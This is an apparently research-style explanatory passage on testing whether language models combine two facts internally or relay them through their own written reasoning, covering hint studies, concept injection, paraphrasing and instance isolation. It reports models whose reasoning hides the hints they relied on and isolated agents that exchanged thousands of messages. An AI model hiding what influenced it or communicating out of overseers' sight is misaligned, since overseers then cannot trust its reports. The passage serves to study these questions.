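A content that the text omits may still have had an influence. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving reasoning models hints about the answers to questions. According to Jia and Mu, the models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

A hint can affect a model's answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this with the two formulas above. The hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, picked at random from the options the model had not originally chosen. They looked at cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the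 hint was present. This text made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The effect through the text was often about as large as the direct effect.

The direct effect was generally the larger of the two when the hint stated the answer outright in the question's formatting, and the effect through the text was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in solved examples. Some of the texts that the AI judge classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it, because a manual check found that the judge missed about two-thirds of the mentions.

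Macar and colleagues found a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose 40 questions on which a hint had made the model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of the model's reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and generated 100 continuations at each step. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. A tester who looks only for an explicit statement of the content could miss this kind of relay.

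### Making the edit a fair test

#### Text the model would not have written

A model may ignore a replacement because it looks out of place. Macar and colleagues compared several ways of inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail. On average, sentences they wrote by hand or took from other models had little effect, and so did sentences the same model had written in another context. It is therefore not enough for the wording to be the model's own. Sentences the model generated at the point of insertion, which the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

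The tester should therefore change as little as possible, ideally one number in a sentence the model has just written. The harmless edit measures how much tampering disrupts the model in general, but not the added effect of a mismatch between a written 2 and a 6 that the model still represents internally. A natural swap avoids that problem because the model produced both numbers itself. If the answer follows the written number in natural swaps but not in edited text, the edit was probably too conspicuous. The two tests should use facts about which the model is about equally uncertain, since otherwise that uncertainty could explain the difference in results.

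#### Noticing and repairing the edit

Reasoning models often detect an edit. von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", became more common immediately after most kinds of edit and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Even a correct step written by another model could prompt a "Wait". Jia and Mu tried to separate models that silently ignored an error from those that openly corrected it, but the share an AI judge classed as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. The number of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions, so scoring the answer is safer than scoring how the model recovered.

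Requiring an immediate answer prevents the model from correcting the altered text first. The tester must also change every earlier mention of the number, since the model could otherwise reread the original. A useful separate condition lets the model continue writing. If it writes "Wait, Reyk's number is 6" when 6 no longer appears anywhere in its context, it must have recovered the number from memory. But if it then answers 3, it may have read the 6 from its own correction, so the answer doesn't show that it combined the two numbers internally.

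#### An original that competes with the replacement

The swap may also fail because the original content is still available. If the prompt gives Reyk's number as 6 and a later sentence gives it as 2, a model might reasonably rely on the prompt. It would then answer 3, even though it might have relied on its own text if the two had agreed.

When the original is in the prompt, the tester can delete it and keep the edited reasoning, much as Macar and colleagues moved text into a prompt without the hint. The model must then process the shortened prompt and the edited reasoning from scratch, because cached states from the first run could still contain the 6. When the original is in the weights, the tester can use a third copy of the model that was never trained on Reyk's number.

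In the invented example, the copy that remembered 6 followed a text containing 2 in 62% of cases. If a copy with no memory of Reyk's number follows the same text in 98% of cases, the text is clear enough to convey the content, and the first copy's memory accounts for the 36-point difference. If the copy with no memory also follows the text in only 62% of cases, the model probably has trouble reading the text or doing the sum, and the swap reveals little about its memory.

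## Checking for fainter cues in the model's outputs

A swap test works only on a cue the tester has found. A split-brain patient's cues may be too slight for an observer to see. Volz and colleagues say researchers must rule out cross-cuing whenever a patient chooses from a limited set of answers.

A model can't cue itself through small muscle movements, and a tester who runs the software can save every token it writes. It is harder to recognise which tokens carry the content. Suppose a model writes a few sentences about Brandt and Reyk without giving either birth year, then answers "Reyk". A search for "1868" would find nothing, even if the text had already given the answer by calling Reyk "the older of the two".

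### Where a cue can appear

The table gives invented examples of cues that could help a model with the question of who was born first.

| Where the cue is | Example | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | The model describes Reyk in more old-fashioned language | Have another system reword the text |
| Order | The model mentions whoever was born first before the other person | Put the names in random order |
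| Length | The model writes more about the older person | Make the two passages equally long |
| First token of a longer answer | The model begins "The composer", which settles the rest | Accept only a one-token answer |
| Earlier turns | The tester asked for Reyk's birth year earlier in the conversation | Ask each question in a new conversation |
| Tool results | A search for Reyk's music returns a page with his dates | Switch the tools off or remove the dates |
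| Saved notes | The model noted Reyk's birth year during another task | Start with an empty memory |

The tester can easily cause the leak from earlier turns by first checking, in the same conversation, that the model knows each year. Both years are then in the text before the real question. A tool can also do the combining, as when the model sends 1871 and 1868 to a calculator that returns the smaller number.

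A tester can look for cues without guessing what form they take. In the locker-number test, the tester collects the model's written reasoning about many people and deletes every direct statement of a number. The tester then trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, to predict each person's random number from the remaining text. If that text contains no cues, the classifier should be right 12.5% of the time on people who were not in its training data. A clearly higher score means that the text still contains cues.

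Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used a similar check on an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, models saw sentences with labels computed from their own internal states, then predicted the labels of new sentences well enough that they seemed able to read those states. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them, and the classifiers did as well as the models or better. When the labels had nothing to do with the sentences' meaning, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label. The models could therefore have predicted the original labels from the sentences alone.

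Such a classifier can find cues the model never uses and miss cues it does use. A more convincing test would give the model content that no text contains.

### Adding a concept to the model's internal states

Researchers can do this with concept injection, which directly adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal states. Lindsey (2026) used it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which the company first released in October 2025.

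To inject "dust", Lindsey first gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its state at one layer, just before it replied. He then subtracted the average state for the same prompt with other words. If h is a state and v is the pattern for dust,

v = h(dust) − average of h(other words).

While the model answered a different prompt, he added this pattern to its states at the same layer:

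new state = old state + s × v,

where s sets the strength. The second prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

#### Why the model's own text must not give the answer away

Lindsey requires that the injected state affect the model's report internally, not through anything the model has already written. Otherwise the state could be relayed through the model's outputs. The injection might make the model write about dust, and the model could then read this and infer that someone had injected the concept of dust.

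This seems to have happened in one of Lindsey's examples. He injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, and Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The patient in Gazzaniga's colour experiment corrected himself in much the same way after he frowned.

Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, identified the concept correctly, and wrote coherently. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way up. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported one.

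*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that 100 trials without a false alarm show only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A model with a 3% rate would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But even a 3% rate would be far below Opus 4.1's success rate.

Lindsey also considered whether the model might say yes only because it was inclined to talk about the concept and a yes would let it do so. He changed the prompt so that the model could discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

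Lindsey's scoring guards against cross-cuing better for the model's "yes" than for its naming of the concept. The model often wrote a sentence or more between the two, and the injection could have influenced those words. In the "poetry" example, Opus 4.1 compared the thought to a whisper and then suggested language or poetry. Reading its own description might have helped it.

#### Stopping the injection before the question

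Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, closed this gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept while the model processed a fixed opening exchange, including a reply they had written for it. They then stopped the injection, asked the model whether it had detected an injected concept, and measured the probability that its next token would be "yes". The model had written nothing under the influence of the injection, so any effect on its answer had to come through the key-value cache.

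When the model was asked without further explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model's earlier internal states can affect later ones and summarised Lindsey's findings. With this document in the prompt, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. The model had to answer with a number from a list, and they repeated each trial with the list in different orders, so a greater tendency to say "death" would not by itself produce the right number. With the most favourable prompt, readings from a late layer were correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the readings carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with 3.17 bits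 for perfect identification.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped the Qwen model lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. When the researchers asked the Qwen model only whether some concept seemed especially salient, it got its best result, 84%, with meaningless filler of the same length as the document. A tester who tried only one prompt could easily reach the wrong conclusion about what a model can detect.

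#### Does a "yes" mean that the model has the concept?

An injection could make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check for this, researchers repeat the injection with questions whose correct answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measures how much the injection shifts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" on each kind of question. In the small models it tested, a general shift towards "yes" explained the entire increase in that preference.

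A general bias toward answering yes does not seem to explain the results for larger models. Lindsey found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions from Opus 4.1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts below 0.2 percentage points on clear factual questions. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 percentage points, and with some prompts it was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Clear factual questions may therefore miss some biases because they are too easy.

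Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that the model may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often mistook these prompted trials for injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced Lindsey's basic finding in large open models, but found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify the concept.

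A model may also notice an injection without reporting it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that removing internal patterns associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* argues that a model may correctly name an injected concept without being aware of the injection's effect on its internal states. Injecting "bread", for example, may directly cause the model to say it is thinking about bread. This is a serious problem for claims about introspection but less of one for a test of joint access, where the only question is whether a content can reach the answer by an internal route. The test has a greater problem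 if a model detects an injection without identifying it, because a general sense that something is odd does not provide the content.

A tester could adapt the method by injecting two concepts at different points in a fixed text, then asking for a one-token answer that depends on both. Success would be good evidence of joint access, because neither concept would have appeared in the text. Failure would be weak evidence against it if the model could identify each concept only 20% of the time, because it would seldom identify both.

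### Rewording what the model has written

When a model reasons freely, the tester cannot fix its text in advance but can have another system paraphrase it, keeping the meaning but not the wording. If the model answers less accurately after reading the paraphrase, something in the original wording may have been helping it.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of a model's reasoning, let the model write the rest, and found no sign that the benefit of reasoning depended on its particular phrasing. However, the model could return to its usual wording when it continued. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) still uses this procedure. A GPT model rewords the first half of another model's reasoning, and the original model then continues from the reworded text. A better test for relay would be to paraphrase all of the reasoning and require an immediate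 answer.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* used training to test whether the wording of a model's reasoning matters. The researchers had a Claude model paraphrase the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for mathematics problems. A model trained on the paraphrases did about as well as one trained on the originals, so the original wording seems to have contained little that helped with those problems. The results were slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the text in separate pieces, which made its style less consistent.

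One reader commented that a stronger test would paraphrase Claude's text while it was still reasoning, so that it never saw its own wording, but that the researchers' exploratory attempt at this had gone badly. This might mean the wording mattered, but the unfamiliar text may also have disrupted the model, as an edit can. Comparing several paraphrasers, including the model itself, would help separate these explanations.

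Sheffield and colleagues discuss paraphrasing as a way to limit how much hidden information written reasoning can carry. They think it is unclear to what extent current models would reason as well from paraphrased text. They also recommend sometimes reading the original, because a paraphrase may leave out true information that the model mentioned but did not need.

#### Cues that survive a paraphrase

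A good paraphrase preserves any cue in the meaning. It might turn "Reyk, the older of the two" into "Reyk, who was born before Brandt", which gives away the answer just as clearly. If accuracy survives paraphrasing, this suggests only that any relay did not depend on the exact words, not that there was no relay. The tester still needs a swap test to learn whether the stated content affects the answer.

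Cues in the order or length of a text may survive too. The paraphrases in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) have about as many words as the originals, which helps isolate the effect of wording but leaves any cue in the length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tests length separately by rewriting a model's reasoning in short and long versions that contain the same steps. It also uses versions with the numbers removed, and both the model itself and a stronger model do the rewriting. It concludes that content matters, not length. To check for cues in the order, a tester can shuffle the sentences that don't depend on one another.

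The paraphraser can also add content that was not in the text. If it has access to Reyk's birth year, it might add the year or correct a wrong one. Using invented facts prevents this as long as the paraphraser has never been exposed to them, so it should be given only the written reasoning, not the question or the correct answer.

### Leaks between separate instances

When a tester gives Brandt's locker number to one instance and Reyk's to another, the messages between the two instances should be their only connection. But if they share a folder, search history or message board, one could read what the other had written, and the tester might mistake this exchange of text for joint access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents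 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Telling the instances not to communicate is not enough, so the tester has to close the connections:

- Each instance needs its own files, memory and tool accounts, and the tester should erase them after every trial. Running the instances at different times does not help if the second can open a file that the first has left behind.
- Any service that both instances can reach should be read-only, and neither should be able to see a record of the other's requests. If they don't need the internet, the tester should disconnect it.
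- The software around the instances should log every message, file access, tool call and tool result. The log should be somewhere that the instances cannot read or change.

Before the real test, the tester can give each instance a random word unrelated to the task and tell it to share the word with the other if it can. If one instance's word appears in the other's log, there is a connection. If neither word appears, the instances may still find a connection later, so the tester should keep logging during the real test.

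The tester can also check the answers for a leak by changing Brandt's number in the first instance while blocking all messages to the second. The second instance's answers should not change systematically, and its score on the modular sum should stay at about 12.5%. If its answers follow the change, information is crossing by a route the tester has not closed. The tester can then use the log to look for that route, starting with whatever the second instance read after the first had received its number.

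## Scoring and interpreting a complete test

A complete test of joint access in a single AI system would have the model answer the same conjunctive questions with free reasoning, with no reasoning and with altered reasoning. As of November 2026, no one appears to have published such a test. The closest published experiment used separate agents, and several studies of single models include part of such a test.

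### The nearest published experiments

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a store for notes. The instructions described the store as each agent's own and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each received half of a problem and could not see the other half. In one run, one agent received 861298 and the other received 659838. Each had to add up the digits of its own number (34 and 39) and then report the product of the two sums, 1326.

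With a shared store, both agents gave the right joint answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the software, which another researcher built from a written protocol, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, neither version produced a joint success in 50 runs. Luck could not have helped much, because an agent that guessed the most common digit sum for its partner's number would be right only about 6% of the time, and both agents had to be right. The agents must have got the missing halves from the shared notes. This is good evidence that separate parts cooperated, but not that either agent had both halves before it read the other's note.

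The experiment also shows how easily a tester could miscount relay. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, GPT-6 Astra's agents went from reading each other's notes in 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50. A system that doesn't relay information under one prompt may do so under another. Agents also read notes without using them. One agent that could solve its problem alone found that another agent had stored 77 under the same name it had used, judged that number incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52.

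For a single model, the closest results come from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, in which two recent models answered most of Greenblatt's sums of two remembered facts without written reasoning. But a sum is easier to guess than a modular sum, because knowing that one number is 76 rules out every total below 76. Greenblatt also did not alter any written reasoning, so the results don't show what the models rely on when they are free to write.

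Other studies give a system two tasks but don't ask it to combine them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model solves a small problem while counting, then reports both numbers, which makes this a listing question. In *Is Consciousness the Brain's Consistency Model?*, Nagarajan measured how much worse groups of small language models did on two coding tasks together than on one alone. Quality fell to 8% of the single-task level when the models took turns at a shared blackboard, and to 25% when they worked in parallel without one. Such a drop suggests that the tasks compete for something, but Nagarajan points out that a simple software lock would produce the same result. The drop also doesn't show whether any process can use both contents.

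Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a "J-space", a small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words and can also use in reasoning. In a commentary on that work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest a future experiment that comes closer to a split brain. It would test whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree.

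### An invented test

The following test and its results are invented. A tester trains a model on the locker numbers, from 0 to 7, of 800 fictional people, with each person's number in a separate document. The tester then pairs the people at random, using each person once, and writes 400 questions that each ask for the sum of a pair's numbers modulo 8. Each of the eight possible answers is correct for 50 questions and is one token long.

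The preliminary checks go well. With both numbers in the prompt, the model immediately gives the right answer to 63 of the 64 possible sums. A copy that never learned the second person's number scores 12%, and one that never learned the first person's scores 13%, which is what guessing would produce. The main results are:

| Measurement | Questions out of 400 | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
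| First person's number, asked alone | 384 | 96% | |
| Second person's number, asked alone | 380 | 95% | |
| Sum, with free reasoning | 360 | 90% | 89% |
| Sum, answer-only | 136 | 34% | 25% |
| Sum, answer-only with filler | 164 | 41% | 33% |
| Answer follows the replacement after a swap | 312 | 78% | |

The first two rows show how well the model could do if it combined every pair it could retrieve. If its errors on the two numbers are independent, it has both numbers for

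0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912,

or about 91% of the questions. Errors may not be independent, but that makes little difference here. The share could be no higher than 95%, if every pair with the first number missing also had the second missing, and no lower than 91%, if no pair had both missing. The 90% score with free reasoning is therefore close to the most the tester could expect.

The same ceiling applies to the answer-only condition only if the model also gave the single numbers without written reasoning.

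### Correcting for guessing

Some of the 136 correct answers in the answer-only condition must be lucky. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with one chance in eight of being right. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × 0.125,

which gives

k = (score − 0.125) / 0.875.

For the three conditions, this works out as follows:

- Free reasoning: (0.90 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.886, or about 89%.
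- Answer-only: (0.34 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.246, or about 25%.
- Answer-only with filler: (0.41 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.326, or about 33%.

In the answer-only condition, then, the model would answer about 98 questions correctly without guessing and would guess on the other 302. About 38 of those guesses would be right, for a total of about 136 correct answers.

The correction matters more when there are fewer possible answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with eight billion parameters scored about 50% on simple two-hop questions about birth years, against 33.3% for guessing. The same kind of correction gives (0.50 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 25%. So those models and the invented one would answer the same share of questions without guessing, although their raw scores are 16 points apart.

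The formula assumes that the model has either full information about an answer or none. A model with partial information that narrowed every question down to three answers and then picked one at random would score 33%, almost the same as the invented model. A tester who can read the probabilities can tell these cases apart. A model with full information about a quarter of the answers should put nearly all its probability on one number for those questions and spread it widely for the others, whereas a model with partial information should favour about three numbers on every question.

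The formula also assumes that the model always answers and that its guesses are right one time in eight. If the model refuses to answer some questions, the correction subtracts for lucky guesses it didn't make. The scores on the copies with one number missing can be used to check the guessing rate, and at 12% and 13% they agree with the theoretical 12.5%.

### How precise the scores are

A different set of 400 questions would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for a score p on n questions is

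1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the answer-only score, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 400) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The resulting range of 29.4% to 38.6% is well above chance. After the correction for guessing, the range is about 19% to 30%, so the tester shouldn't rely on the exact figure of 25%.

The gain from filler is less certain. If the tester had used a different random set of 400 questions in each condition, the margin for the 7-point difference would be

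1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 400 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 400) = 0.067,

or 6.7 points. The true gain could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 13.7 points, which barely excludes zero.

#### Why every condition should use the same questions

Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. If a pair of people's numbers are hard for the model to recall, they are hard in both conditions, so that difficulty doesn't add to the apparent difference between the conditions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison.

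Suppose filler turns 44 wrong answers into right ones and 16 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 28 questions, or 7 points as before. Writing g for the answers gained and l for those lost, the margin is

1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n = 1.96 × √(60 − 28² / 400) / 400 = 0.037.

The true gain is now likely to be between 3.3 and 10.7 points. If success in one condition were independent of success in the other, about 188 answers would change instead of 60, and the margin of error would return to 6.7 points. The margin is narrower because the model tends to get the same questions right in both conditions.

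*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on mathematics problems from 45% to 51%, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷. That gain is slightly smaller than the one in the invented example but far more certain. If the two conditions used separate random samples, a tester would need about 3,500 problems in each to reach that p-value.

Using the same questions also lets the tester follow each one through the whole test, for example to see whether the model ignores a swap on the very questions it answers without writing.

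#### When 400 questions are worth fewer

These margins assume that the results of different questions are independent. If the tester had made the 400 questions from only 40 people, each person would appear in 20 of them, and one forgotten number would spoil all 20. Asking the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the unpaired comparison above, its margin would be between 11 and 17 points, and the interval around the 7-point gain from filler would include zero.

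### What the invented results mean

Most of the model's success depends on its written reasoning. Without it, the score falls by 56 points, from 90% to 34%. Filler restores 7 of those points, so the extra positions explain roughly an eighth of the drop. The other 49 points depend on something that filler doesn't provide, either the message in the text or the chance to return a late result to the first layer.

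The message is the more likely explanation because 78% of the answers after the swap matched the new number, while confusion alone would produce a match about 12.5% of the time.

The tester also needs to know what happened in the other 22% of cases. Suppose 10% of the answers still fit the original number and 12% fit neither number. The model gets 89% right and 11% wrong after a harmless rewording, so the swap caused hardly any extra confusion. In the 10% of cases where the answer still fit the original number, the model probably used the number it remembered. This explanation is more convincing if the model also got most of those questions right in the answer-only condition.

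*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why these outcomes need separate counts. One agent sent another a fact as internal vectors instead of text. When the researchers replaced the fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases but chose the answer that fitted the replacement in only 72.9%. Counting every change as use of the new fact would have overstated the effect by 16.5 points. The receiver also scored 72.9% with the original fact, so it followed the replacement about as well as the original.

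The model answers about a quarter of the invented questions without writing and about a third with filler, so a minority of them do not need the text. It did no better than guessing on the copies with a missing number, so shortcuts are an unlikely explanation. If the model has no internal loop, the result without filler is good evidence that both numbers were jointly available within one forward pass for some pairs. The tester should report the share of such pairs rather than claim that the model has or lacks joint access.

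### Three other patterns

The table below shows other ways the same test could have come out. The first row repeats the invented results, and the other rows are also invented.

| Pattern | Free reasoning | Answer-only | With filler | Answers that follow the swap | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most success depends on the text | 90% | 34% | 41% | 78% | Joint access without text for a minority of questions, and probably relay for most of the rest |
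| No dependence on the text | 90% | 88% | 89% | 74% | Joint access without text, although altered text can still mislead the model |
| Full dependence on the text | 90% | 13% | 12% | 88% | Joint access by the model and its text together, with no evidence of it otherwise |
| Text written after the answer is settled | 90% | 88% | 89% | 3% | Joint access without text, and the written numbers hardly affect the answer |

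In the second and fourth patterns, the model can answer without writing, and the results differ only when the tester alters the text. In the second, the model answers with the written number instead of the one it has stored internally, so a tester who ran only the swap test would wrongly conclude that it needs the text. In the fourth, it keeps its original answer, which is why the 3% is below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

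A 2-point difference between free reasoning and answer-only does not rule out dependence. With separate samples, the margin of error would be about 4.3 points, so the true drop could be as large as 6.3. The tester should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter. If the limit is 5 points, these figures cannot rule out a larger drop, and the tester needs more questions or a paired comparison. Similarly, a score of 13% in the third pattern is compatible with the model knowing up to about 4% of the answers without writing.

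Published results come close to both extremes. Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without reasoning or filler. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect with reasoning on problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, but soon fell to chance without it. Those problems can require many dependent steps, so the fall may show a limit on serial computation rather than a failure to combine two contents. The modular sum avoids most of this doubt because the invented model can do it at once when given both numbers.

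Results that fit none of the four rows can still be informative. For instance, if filler alone raised the score from 34% to 85%, the model would mainly need extra computation, regardless of the swap test result.

### Common misreadings

The results of Balesni and colleagues suggest that a low answer-only score may only reflect how the model learned the facts, so it does not prove that the model contains two subjects. Even a real lack of unity would not show that nothing in the model was conscious. Schwitzgebel suggests that unity may be a feature of human consciousness that a conscious AI system need not share.

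A high score does not prove consciousness either, since a pocket calculator also uses two numbers in one operation when it adds them. The Anthropic researchers who described the J-space treat access as purely functional and take no position on whether it involves subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache do think that consciousness consists in the right kind of access, but they mean that many different processes can use the information flexibly, which success at one kind of sum would not establish.

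Finding both numbers in a model's internal states doesn't prove that it used them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B accepted a value it had been shown in 46.7% of cases. Part of its internal state could be read as words such as "incorrect". Replacing that part did not change the acceptance rate, but replacing the rest of the state reduced the rate to zero, so the readable part reflected the model's verdict without causing it.

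A failed swap doesn't rule out relay. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a model may use its reasoning tokens to record a computation in a way people can't discover by reading them. The tester may have changed the number a person would notice while the model relied on something else in the text.

An overall gain can also hide effects that cancel out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) found that messages between agents could have similar total effects but different mixes of helpful and harmful components, which offset each other. Written reasoning can likewise change many answers but barely change the score, as it did on the logic questions Lanham and colleagues used.

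### A checklist for someone else's study

- Could a system with only one of the contents beat the guessing rate? The researchers should have measured this by withholding each content in turn.
- Could the system retrieve each content alone, and do the operation when it had both in front of it?
- Was the answer-only condition free of hidden reasoning? The tests in *Reasoning about Reasoning* left out Claude models because the researchers could not switch theirs off.
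- Did the researchers include filler or a repeated question as a control?
- After a swap, how many answers followed the replacement, how many fitted the original and how many did neither?
- Did every condition use the same questions, and do the margins allow for people, facts or questions that appear more than once?
- Did the researchers fix the scoring rules before they saw the results? Abrahamsson and colleagues found that how strictly the software read replies could noticeably change a model's measured behaviour.
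- Did they try the whole procedure on cases where they knew the answer? *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) applied the models from a human test to simulated data with a gradual range of responses. At one setting, they wrongly found two distinct states in 651 of 1,000 simulations. For a test of joint access, a model with both numbers in its prompt and two instances that can only exchange text would provide suitable known cases.
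- Does the conclusion say which system combined the contents, by what route and for what share of the questions?
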